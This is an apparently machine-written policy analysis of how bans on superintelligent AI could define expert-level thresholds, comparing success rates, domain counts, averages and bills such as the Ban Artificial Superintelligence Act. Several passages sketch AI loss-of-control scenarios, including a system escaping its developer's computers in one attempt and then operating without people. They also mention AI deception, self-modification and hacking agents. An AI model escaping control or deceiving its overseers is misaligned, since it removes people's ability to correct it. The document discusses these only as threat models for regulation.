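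The failures matter more for whether AI can replace people. A bank that uses AI to approve loans must expect fraudsters to search for tricks that fool the system. Once they find one, they can use it on every copy, whereas a trick that fools one loan officer may not fool the next. Reliability on ordinary applications would therefore overstate how well the system could do the job.

### How people are judged

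People expect different levels of reliability from different experts. A mathematician can become famous for one proof after years of failed attempts, because others can check the proof and ignore the failures. An airline would not employ a pilot who landed safely only nine times out of ten. The reliability people require depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can catch it in time.

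Experts also fail more often than a phrase like "expert level" suggests. On GPQA, experts got only about two-thirds of the questions in their own fields right. A legal threshold of 90% on that test would be well above the typical expert's score.

METR's method has a similar gap. It bases task lengths only on the times of experts who succeeded, although others gave up, gave wrong answers or ran out of time. If experts complete 60% of eight-hour tasks, a system that completes 50% of them is close to expert level. To interpret a 50% success rate, a regulator needs to know how often experts succeed on the same tasks.

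The AI and the human expert should also have the same number of attempts. An expert who succeeds 60% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Comparing the best of five AI attempts with a single human attempt would make the AI look much stronger than it is.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. Two systems that each fail 10% of the time are not equally competent if one leaves work unfinished and the other invents legal cases. IBTimes UK describes a test of legal work in which any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, which is close to how a court would treat it.

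### What a success costs

A low success rate may not stop an employer from using AI if attempts are cheap. When failed attempts have no other cost, the average cost of a success is:

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ p

Suppose an expert charges $800 for a task and succeeds 90% of the time, or about $890 per success. An AI system succeeds only 25% of the time, but each attempt costs $20, and a person charges $100 an hour to check the result.

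| Checking time per attempt | Cost per attempt, with checking | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None, because a computer checks the result | $20 | $80 |
| 1 hour | $120 | $480 |
| 3 hours | $320 | $1,280 |

The same unreliable system is cheaper than the expert if checking its work takes one hour, but not if it takes three. AI can therefore start replacing experts at a low success rate where work is easy to check, but only at a much higher rate where checking is harder.

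But attempts can be expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI claims that on a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. At that ratio, a user could buy about 20 attempts by Astra for the price of one by Fable 5.2. A threshold based on the best attempt must therefore limit the number of attempts or the amount of computation. If it limited spending instead, a price cut could move a model over the threshold.

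### Matching the success rate to the harm

One success is enough when failed attempts have little consequence and the result is easy to check. Hacking often meets both conditions, because an attacker can try again after a failure and can see at once whether a break-in has worked. A system that succeeds 5% of the time can be a serious threat if it can try 50 times, but a rule that required 50% reliability would not cover it.

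Defenders can lower an attacker's chance of success by responding to failed attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting them, and they then block all further attempts. The chance that the attacker succeeds first falls from 92% to about 34%. That is still high, but the drop shows that the right number of attempts for a test depends on how many an attacker could realistically make.

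In laboratory work, by contrast, if a model gives a beginner 50 plans for an experiment and only one is correct, the beginner may be unable to recognise it, and each wrong plan takes weeks of work. A trained scientist could reject many of the bad plans on sight. The single-attempt rate therefore better measures the help a beginner gets, while the best of several attempts better indicates what a skilled user could achieve.

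A system usually has to be dependable to replace workers. An accountant's clients need correct accounts every year, and most can't check the work themselves. Where the harm is job displacement, a system should count as expert-level when it succeeds about as often as qualified practitioners and makes serious errors no more often than they do.

Long operations without human help need even more reliability. If a system that ran its own data centre made 100 critical decisions a year and got each one right 99% of the time, it would have about a 37% chance of getting through the year without a serious error. Backups and the ability to recover would improve those odds, but an occasional brilliant decision would not improve them much.

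Loss of control involves both standards. A system might need to succeed only once to escape from its developer's computers, perhaps through one of many copies, but it would have to run long operations dependably to survive afterwards without people's help. A test of dependability alone could therefore permit a system that can escape but not survive for long, and such a system could do a lot of damage before it failed.

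The success rate of qualified practitioners is the most sensible standard for a ban aimed mainly at wholesale replacement. A lower rate would cover many systems that still need a person to check everything they do. For hacking and escape, the law should instead count any success within a fixed number of attempts, which would cover some systems that are unreliable at ordinary work.

If a law requires dependability, a regulator can still use a lower success rate as a warning. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 11 times its 80% horizon, or roughly three and a half doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, in about a year AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks it now completes half the time. If the 80% horizon instead grew as slowly as it did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this would take much longer.

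## Uneven abilities: one domain, most domains or an overall score

Once a law has fixed the comparison group and the success rate, a regulator can score an AI system in each domain. The regulator must still decide whether the system as a whole is banned, and its scores may differ widely between domains. A system might outperform lawyers and chemists but be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. Whether it is legal then depends on how the law combines the scores.

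### Why AI abilities are uneven

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. Professional exams rely on such regularities. For example, a bar exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember a client the next day, because almost everyone who passes can.

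AI models show a similar pattern. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyzes a broader set of benchmarks, puts the share at about half. Such figures can exaggerate how closely abilities are linked, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

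A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model's abilities are even. Suppose every new model improves by the same amount in law and in drawing, but drawing started far behind. The correlation between law and drawing scores across models would be perfect, but each model would still be much worse at drawing than at law.

The link between abilities may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer's common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. The later group contains only four models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

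Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent view. After it removed the common factor, the largest remaining pattern was that Anthropic's Claude models were good at working as agents but weak at vision and perhaps at mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

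The difference matters for a ban because, in a contingent world, a developer can choose which abilities to leave weak, and a regulator can't infer the level of those abilities from the strong ones.

### One system under different rules

A regulator tests a hypothetical system in ten domains, on a scale where the expert score is 1.0. The system scores 1.3 in six domains, 1.0 in two and 0.4 in the other two.

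The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

(6 × 1.3 + 2 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 1.06

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, which gives low scores more influence:

(1.3^6 × 1.0^2 × 0.4^2)^(1/10) ≈ 0.97

The system is therefore above expert level on one average and below it on the other. The minimum, which is its score in its weakest domain, is 0.4.

| The ban covers a system that | Result | Does it cover this one? |
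|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds experts in any domain | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Matches or exceeds experts in most domains | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Exceeds experts in most domains | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Matches or exceeds experts in essentially all domains, defined as nine of ten | 8 of 10 | No |
| Matches or exceeds experts in every domain (the minimum) | 0.4 | No |
| Matches or exceeds experts overall, by arithmetic mean | 1.06 | Yes |
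| Matches or exceeds experts overall, by geometric mean | 0.97 | No |
| Matches or exceeds experts overall, with half the weight on the two most dangerous domains | 1.15 if it scores 1.3 in both, 0.81 if it scores 0.4 in both | Depends on the domains |

A statute that said only "overall" would leave a court to choose how to average a system's abilities across domains. "Essentially all" is just as vague, because a court would have to decide how many domains are enough. Suppose it decided on eight out of ten, and a system at least matched experts in eight domains but exceeded them in fewer. A ban on systems that match experts would cover that system, but a ban on systems that exceed experts would not.

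Averages are also a problem because they need a scale. It is fairly easy to establish whether a system exceeds or falls short of an expert, but "1.3 times as good as an expert" may not mean anything. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes this point about AI measures in general. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. For example, someone who gets six questions right on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

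If the experts in the example answer 70% of questions correctly in every domain, the system answers 91% correctly in its six best domains and 28% in its two worst. A regulator could just as reasonably count mistakes instead of correct answers. Experts make more than three times as many mistakes as the system in its best domains (30% against 9%), while the system makes 2.4 times as many as experts in its worst. The geometric mean of the ratio of expert mistakes to system mistakes is about 1.73, so the same answers that put the system just short of expert level now put it far above.

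A count of domains gives the same result on either scale, because it depends only on whether the system did at least as well as the experts in each domain. The same is true of a rule that requires expert level in at least one domain or in all of them. This is a strong reason for a legislature to prefer counts to averages. However, a count ignores the size of each gap, so it treats a near miss and a complete failure the same.

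### Ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

The most detailed published attempt to combine uneven abilities into one score is *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 30 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The test covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The paper gives scores from October 2025 for two models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

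| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, even though the memory tests use tasks that people find easy, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day. Its total score of 57 does not show this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

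Critics have objected to the way the test adds up scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would earn nine points for speed, and asks whether a system that retains no new information can be generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, generalises the objection. An arithmetic mean lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, and Fourati proposes a family of averages that limits how far they can:

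M = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score. For the hypothetical system, these four values are 1.06, 0.97, 0.86 and 0.4. The verdict changes when p is about 0.26, and a legislature would have no obvious reason to choose a value above or below that.

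Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% with the arithmetic mean (a point above the published total), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles the zero for memory storage. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces that score with 0.0001%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. A regulator can rarely tell an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so a geometric mean is an unreliable basis for a ban when any score is close to zero.

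Fourati avoids choosing a single p by averaging the results for all values between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. Fourati argues that this score is realistic because GPT-5 also scored low on ARC-AGI-2, at roughly 10% to 18% depending on the version. But the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

The criticism applies better to partial scores than to the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability at 10 points, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics gets no more credit for it than a competent one. A system can reach 100 only by passing everything, so the test for AGI sets a minimum for every ability, though it looks like an average. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also interprets the definition as requiring parity across the full profile. Under a similar cap, the hypothetical system would score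 0.88 instead of 1.06.

If a law sets the threshold below 100, a system's strengths can again offset its weaknesses. At 90, a ban would cover a system with amnesia and no other weakness. Setting the threshold at 100 would exempt a system that could do everything except keep a musical beat, because rhythm, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is worth one point.

The test also measures something different from Aguirre's intelligence axis, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that well-educated adults commonly have and left out specialised professional skills. A system could score 100 and still be unable to do a virologist's job, while one that scored well below 100 could replace most accountants. The total is therefore a better measure of generality than of expert performance.

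### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A regulator could instead use a statistical index that draws on many existing benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 of them, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

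C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks that were used. It therefore works even after models reach the maximum score on older benchmarks, which is its main advantage over a plain average.

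The method has limits as a legal test, several of which Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula gives each model a single capability score, so it predicts that a more capable model will do better on every benchmark. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

The assumption fails more clearly when people and AI models are placed on the same scale. Members of the public did far better than GPT-5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but on GPQA's science questions even skilled non-experts did far worse than o3, which is older than GPT-5. A single number therefore can't correctly rank an ordinary person against GPT-5 on both tests.

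The size of a lead on the index also depends on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by convention, not because anyone has measured equal steps in intelligence. The index's zero point is also a convention, so a statute could not sensibly ban systems "twice as capable" as an expert. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper and scores 150 on the current index.

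Even with a simple cutoff on an overall score, it would be unclear whether many models exceed it. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 158.6, with an uncertainty interval from 156.1 to 161.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. A threshold of 160 would fall inside both intervals.

The index is better suited to deciding which models need closer examination. A high value shows that a model does well on difficult benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, but not whether it has matched experts in any particular profession. Epoch AI's separate scores for software engineering and mathematics come closer to showing that, but they cover only two domains.

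### How domains are counted

Every rule that uses a list of domains depends on how someone drew up the list. The table shows what happens if a regulator merges the hypothetical system's two weak domains into one, or splits each into two, with every weak domain still scoring 0.4.

| List | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Matches or exceeds experts | Exceeds experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak domains merged (nine in all) | 1.13 | 1.08 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
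| Original list (ten) | 1.06 | 0.97 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Weak domains split (twelve) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The same system is above expert level on both averages if domains are merged and below it on both if they are split. With twelve domains, it no longer exceeds experts in most of them, because it does so in exactly six.

The same choices affect published results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list in *A Definition of AGI* with an earlier list of 16 human abilities. The earlier list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. *A Definition of AGI* counts them as two and omits six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. If it had merged the two kinds of memory, GPT-5's total would have been 61% instead of 57%. If it had kept its ten abilities and added the six others, and GPT-5 had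 scored zero on those six, the total would have been about 36%.

Leaving out smell is reasonable in a test of the mind, but it shows that a psychological theory doesn't by itself determine which abilities belong on the list. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight.

The number of domains matters most for the strictest rule, "every domain", and the loosest, "any domain". Suppose a system has a 95% chance of reaching expert level in each domain, independently of the others. It has about a 60% chance of reaching that level in all of ten domains, but only a 0.6% chance in all of 100. A developer trying to escape an "every domain" rule would therefore ask for a long, detailed list. Under an "any domain" rule, the same developer would want a short list of broad domains, where a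 narrow strength is less likely to show.

A legislature could limit such disputes by adopting a list that somebody else made for another purpose, such as a national classification of occupations. It should also fix the list before anyone tests the systems in question and specify who may change it and how often, because an agency could otherwise legalise or ban a product by reorganising the list.

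### Leaving one ability weak on purpose

A developer might also respond to a ban by keeping a system just within the legal limit. The rule determines how hard this is. Suppose a system scores 1.3 in all ten domains and its developer wants to sell it legally.

| The ban covers a system that | What the developer must weaken |
|---|---|
| Matches experts in any domain | All ten domains, to just below 1.0 |
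| Matches experts in most domains | Five domains, to just below 1.0 |
| Matches experts in nine of ten domains | Two domains, to just below 1.0 |
| Matches experts in every domain | One domain, to just below 1.0 |
| Matches experts by geometric mean | One domain, to about 0.09 |
| Matches experts by arithmetic mean | Two domains to zero and a third to below 0.9 |

An "every domain" rule is by far the easiest to evade. A developer could make the system slightly worse than experts at interpreting sound and leave everything else intact. A rule based on the arithmetic mean is much harder to evade, which is an advantage even though the mean depends on the scale.

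The weakness may not last once customers have the system. Someone could give a model without long-term memory a file to write notes in and read the next day. A model that can't see could receive written descriptions of images from another model, and one that is bad at arithmetic could use a calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues call existing workarounds of this kind "capability contortions". Developers make up for missing memory by giving a model very long inputs, such as all the code in a project, and for unreliable recall by letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle, and doubt that long inputs can replace memory on tasks that take days or weeks.

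This is a good reason to exclude tools from a test of what a model can do by itself, but a ban has a different purpose. If a model can do the prohibited work with a notes file, it matters little to the public that the model can't do it alone. A regulator should therefore test a system with the tools and other models that users could readily attach to it. A drafter could require this by applying Aguirre's phrase "easily be made to perform" to intelligence as well as autonomy.

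The law would also need to settle who is responsible for the combination. A developer who sells a model without memory but publishes instructions for adding it is more responsible than one whose customer spends a year building a new memory system. One workable rule would hold the developer responsible for additions that an ordinary skilled user could make at modest cost, and the user responsible for anything beyond that.

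### Whether a weakness makes a system safe

The case for a minimum rule is that one serious weakness can limit what a system does with its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts. A system that forgets each day's events would struggle to run a company or stay hidden from its developers for months, however well it reasons.

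A weakness limits a system only on tasks that need the missing ability. Hacking doesn't require musical ability, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't match people in every field. A threshold based on a system's lowest score across a broad list of abilities will often exempt it because of a weakness unrelated to the danger.

A weakness can also disappear quickly. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage rises from 0% to 30% while its other abilities stay the same. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. If memory is the bottleneck, one engineering advance could remove most of the protection, and a regulator watching the arithmetic mean would see little change.

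A second model can also fill a gap. Suppose another system scores 1.0 in the two domains where the hypothetical system is weak and 0.5 everywhere else. It averages 0.6 and looks harmless. If each task goes to whichever system does it better, the pair scores 1.3 in six domains and 1.0 in four. An "every domain" rule would permit each system separately, although together they at least match experts in every domain.

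Real combinations would usually do somewhat worse than this. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many tasks need several abilities at once. Understanding a film takes sight, hearing and working memory, and a written description of a scene may omit the detail that matters. A regulator would therefore have to test the pair and not just take the better score in each domain.

Treating combinations as single systems creates a problem for Aguirre's own programme. He wants developers to combine controllable tools into sophisticated systems under human oversight. Such a combination might be strong in both generality and intelligence, and its legality under a three-part ban would then depend entirely on its autonomy.

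Another position is that only dangerous domains should count. *A Definition of AGI* gives some support to this, because it defines several kinds of AI that don't have to be good at everything and could arrive before or after AGI. They include systems that can create pandemic pathogens, attack critical infrastructure, sustain themselves indefinitely or carry out all of AI research.

Weighting an average by danger is a poor way to act on this idea. If a system scores 1.3 in hacking and 0.4 in virology, the average is 0.85, but its weakness in virology doesn't make its hacking less dangerous. For separate dangers like these, it makes more sense to apply the rule when a system reaches the threshold in any listed domain.

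A short list of dangerous domains can't replace a broader test. Wholesale replacement of workers depends on ordinary skills across many jobs, and a system might escape human control by combining planning, persuasion and memory, which a list of weapons-related subjects would not include. A count across many domains suits these dangers better. If the prohibition covered any system at expert level in most domains, or in a stated share such as eight of ten, a few irrelevant weaknesses would not exempt it.

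An "any domain" rule would cover narrow systems such as AlphaFold unless the law tested generality separately. Even with that test, the rule would barely distinguish between general models, because nearly all of them exceed people at something, if only rapid arithmetic. An "every domain" rule would cover too few systems, because it would test for breadth a second time and exempt a general system with one weak spot. Counting domains avoids both problems if the count covers only those in which the system shows some competence or its developer claims it does, with a minimum number so that a developer can't shorten the list by disclaiming the rest.

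## How laws and proposed bans word the threshold

Campaigners and legislators have mostly written thresholds that do not specify how to count domains or which humans to compare AI with. They use short phrases such as "all humans", "most domains" and "expert-level assistance". A system that is strong in some domains and weak in others can easily meet one of these thresholds but not another.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

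The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which has more than 70,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

The sentence the signatories endorsed does not define superintelligence. According to an introductory paragraph, many AI companies hope to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release announcing the statement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks".

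A system that beat everyone at 70% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent on Hardin's definition but not on the one in the introductory paragraph. Both definitions require the system to outperform all humans, which no test on a sample of people can establish. The word "significantly" adds a margin of unspecified size. Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, predicts in the press release that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years, but a system at that level would meet neither definition.

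This loose wording does little harm in a campaign, because people who disagree about the exact level can all sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, says in the press release that the statement is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A legislature would have to be more exact, and would first need to define "superintelligence". Common Dreams reported that President Trump directed his administration in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. A federal law that used the term without defining it might therefore seem to cover all AI.

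### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had written a much fuller definition a month before the statement. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, applies the term "artificial superintelligence" to AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone can easily modify to have them:

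1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptation.
3. It can potentially change or improve itself without human help, and these changes "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

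The first characteristic is close to Aguirre's autonomy. The second combines his intelligence and generality, and the third has no equivalent among his axes. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make the third easy to meet, since a model that writes software well could arguably alter the software that runs it. In practice, the first two would mostly determine whether an AI counts as superintelligence.

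The second characteristic requires only that AI match people, which is a low standard for superintelligence. Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, uses nearly the same wording for AGI, which it defines as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Superintelligence usually means something well beyond AGI, so a drafter who borrowed a definition from one of these bills could easily set the threshold at AGI when they meant superintelligence, or the reverse.

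The phrase "most domains or tasks" also contains two different tests. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks, with 60 in software and 40 spread over nine other domains. A system that matches people on every software task and fails everything else would reach human level on most tasks but in only one of the ten domains. Because of the "or", it would meet the second characteristic.

These problems have few legal consequences, because Hawley and Blumenthal do not propose to ban superintelligence. Their bill covers developers of "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) on request. A developer that deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

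Officials would use the definition of superintelligence only in their research. They would tell Congress how close the tested systems were to it and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. A badly worded definition might make their report confusing, but no one could be imprisoned because of it.

S. 2938 also has a sensible rule for changing the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an "advanced" system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and has had no floor debate, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

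### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would make superintelligence illegal. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition between 3 and 23 September. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities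 across most domains".

The new wording is much narrower. The table applies both versions to four hypothetical systems that a regulator has compared with humans in ten domains.

| System | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humans in six domains, equal in two, worse in two | Covered (8 of 10) | Covered (6 of 10) |
| Better in four, equal in four, worse in two | Covered (8 of 10) | Not covered (4 of 10) |
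| Better in four, worse in six | Arguable (4 of 10) | Not covered (4 of 10) |
| Equal in all ten | Covered (10 of 10) | Not covered (0 of 10) |

The last system could replace people in every kind of work if it were cheap enough, yet its developer could sell it under the September 23 wording. That gap is serious if the ban is meant to prevent wholesale replacement, but it matters less if the ban is meant to keep AI from becoming too capable for people to oversee.

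Sanders seems to have the second purpose mainly in mind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he asks whether people want an AI that "becomes smarter than human beings" and could then act outside their control. His office's 3 September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, already referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", although that day's summary also included systems that only match it. The later wording may therefore be a correction rather than a retreat from the broader threshold in the summary.

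The change from "match" to "exceed" also affects what a regulator must prove. Suppose experts score 70% on a test, and a system answers 200 similar questions. Even if the regulator treats the experts' 70% as exact, the system would need to score about 76% before the regulator could be 95% confident that it was better than the experts. A score of 74% would be good evidence that the system at least roughly matches experts, but not that it exceeds them.

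Neither version specifies which humans a system must exceed. If the comparison is with an ordinary adult, the leading models may already exceed humans in many academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's o3, for example, far outscored skilled non-experts on GPQA's science questions. But no current model is close to exceeding the best specialists in most domains.

Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on his personal blog, that no model on the market meets the definition, because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can do. But a system can fail some of an intern's tasks and still exceed humans in most domains, as the first system in the table does. He is probably right that the sponsors didn't intend to cover current models, since they speak of superintelligence as something to prevent, but a court would have to infer the comparison group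 from that intention.

### The second test and the precursors

A system also counts as superintelligent under Sanders and Casar's definition if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. This second test has no human comparison, list of domains or requirement of breadth, so it could cover a system with uneven abilities that the first test misses.

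The 3 September summary had a looser version, under which "undermining" the US government was enough. A system that ran an effective disinformation campaign might have met that standard, although it would be nowhere near capable of overthrowing a government.

Ganglani thinks a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably pass the second test, but that depends on the wording. The Los Angeles Times describes the test as whether a system can "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that can only design a pathogen would probably fall outside that version, however dangerous it was, because someone else would have to execute the plan.

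Such a model might instead fall under a separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. None of these requires human-level performance across most domains.

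The precursors could cover more systems than the ban on superintelligence itself. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing falsehood, so a literal reading of the capacity to "deceive humans" would cover ordinary products. Self-modification is also a matter of degree, and Ganglani points out that software that automatically tunes a model's settings is already a weak form of self-improvement. How the law defined each precursor could therefore matter more to developers than the line between human and superhuman.

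The two bills also treat autonomy differently. A system that answers questions better than humans in most domains, but acts only when someone asks it to, would lack autonomy, the first of Hawley and Blumenthal's characteristics. Sanders and Casar would ban it anyway, because their first test concerns only performance. Their bill can therefore ban a system that doesn't combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a mistake in its intelligence threshold would have larger effects than in a ban that requires all three.

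### The pause and the penalties

A separate part of the bill would pause the development of advanced AI. The Standard reports that the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938, and that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that threshold each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying an advanced system.

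The bill's most immediate restriction depends on computation, not human ability. A developer can count operations before starting a training run but can't know in advance in how many domains the finished model will exceed humans.

Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people who act outside any company, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

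Both versions of the bill are still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times gives them long odds in a Congress under Republican control.

### Laws already on the books

California, New York and the European Union have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, but none bans a system because it has reached human level.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) comes closest to a threshold based on expertise. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk that a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Each violation of the law can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

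"Expert-level assistance" can mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that enables the user to perform like an expert. The leading models of 2025 may have met the first standard in virology, given their exam scores, but the laboratory trial produced little evidence that they enabled beginners to perform like experts.

This ambiguity is tolerable in California, because a developer that takes the broader reading only has to write about more risks. In a ban, the choice between the two readings would determine whether the model was legal. The phrase is still easier to apply than a general comparison with humans, because its subject is narrow enough that a regulator can recruit weapons specialists to judge the assistance.

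The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 did not measure models against human experts. It concerned models that could help cause mass harm, either through weapons or by acting without meaningful human intervention in ways that would be crimes if a human did them. The second criterion refers to human conduct rather than human ability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law.

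Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Developers of models that present systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

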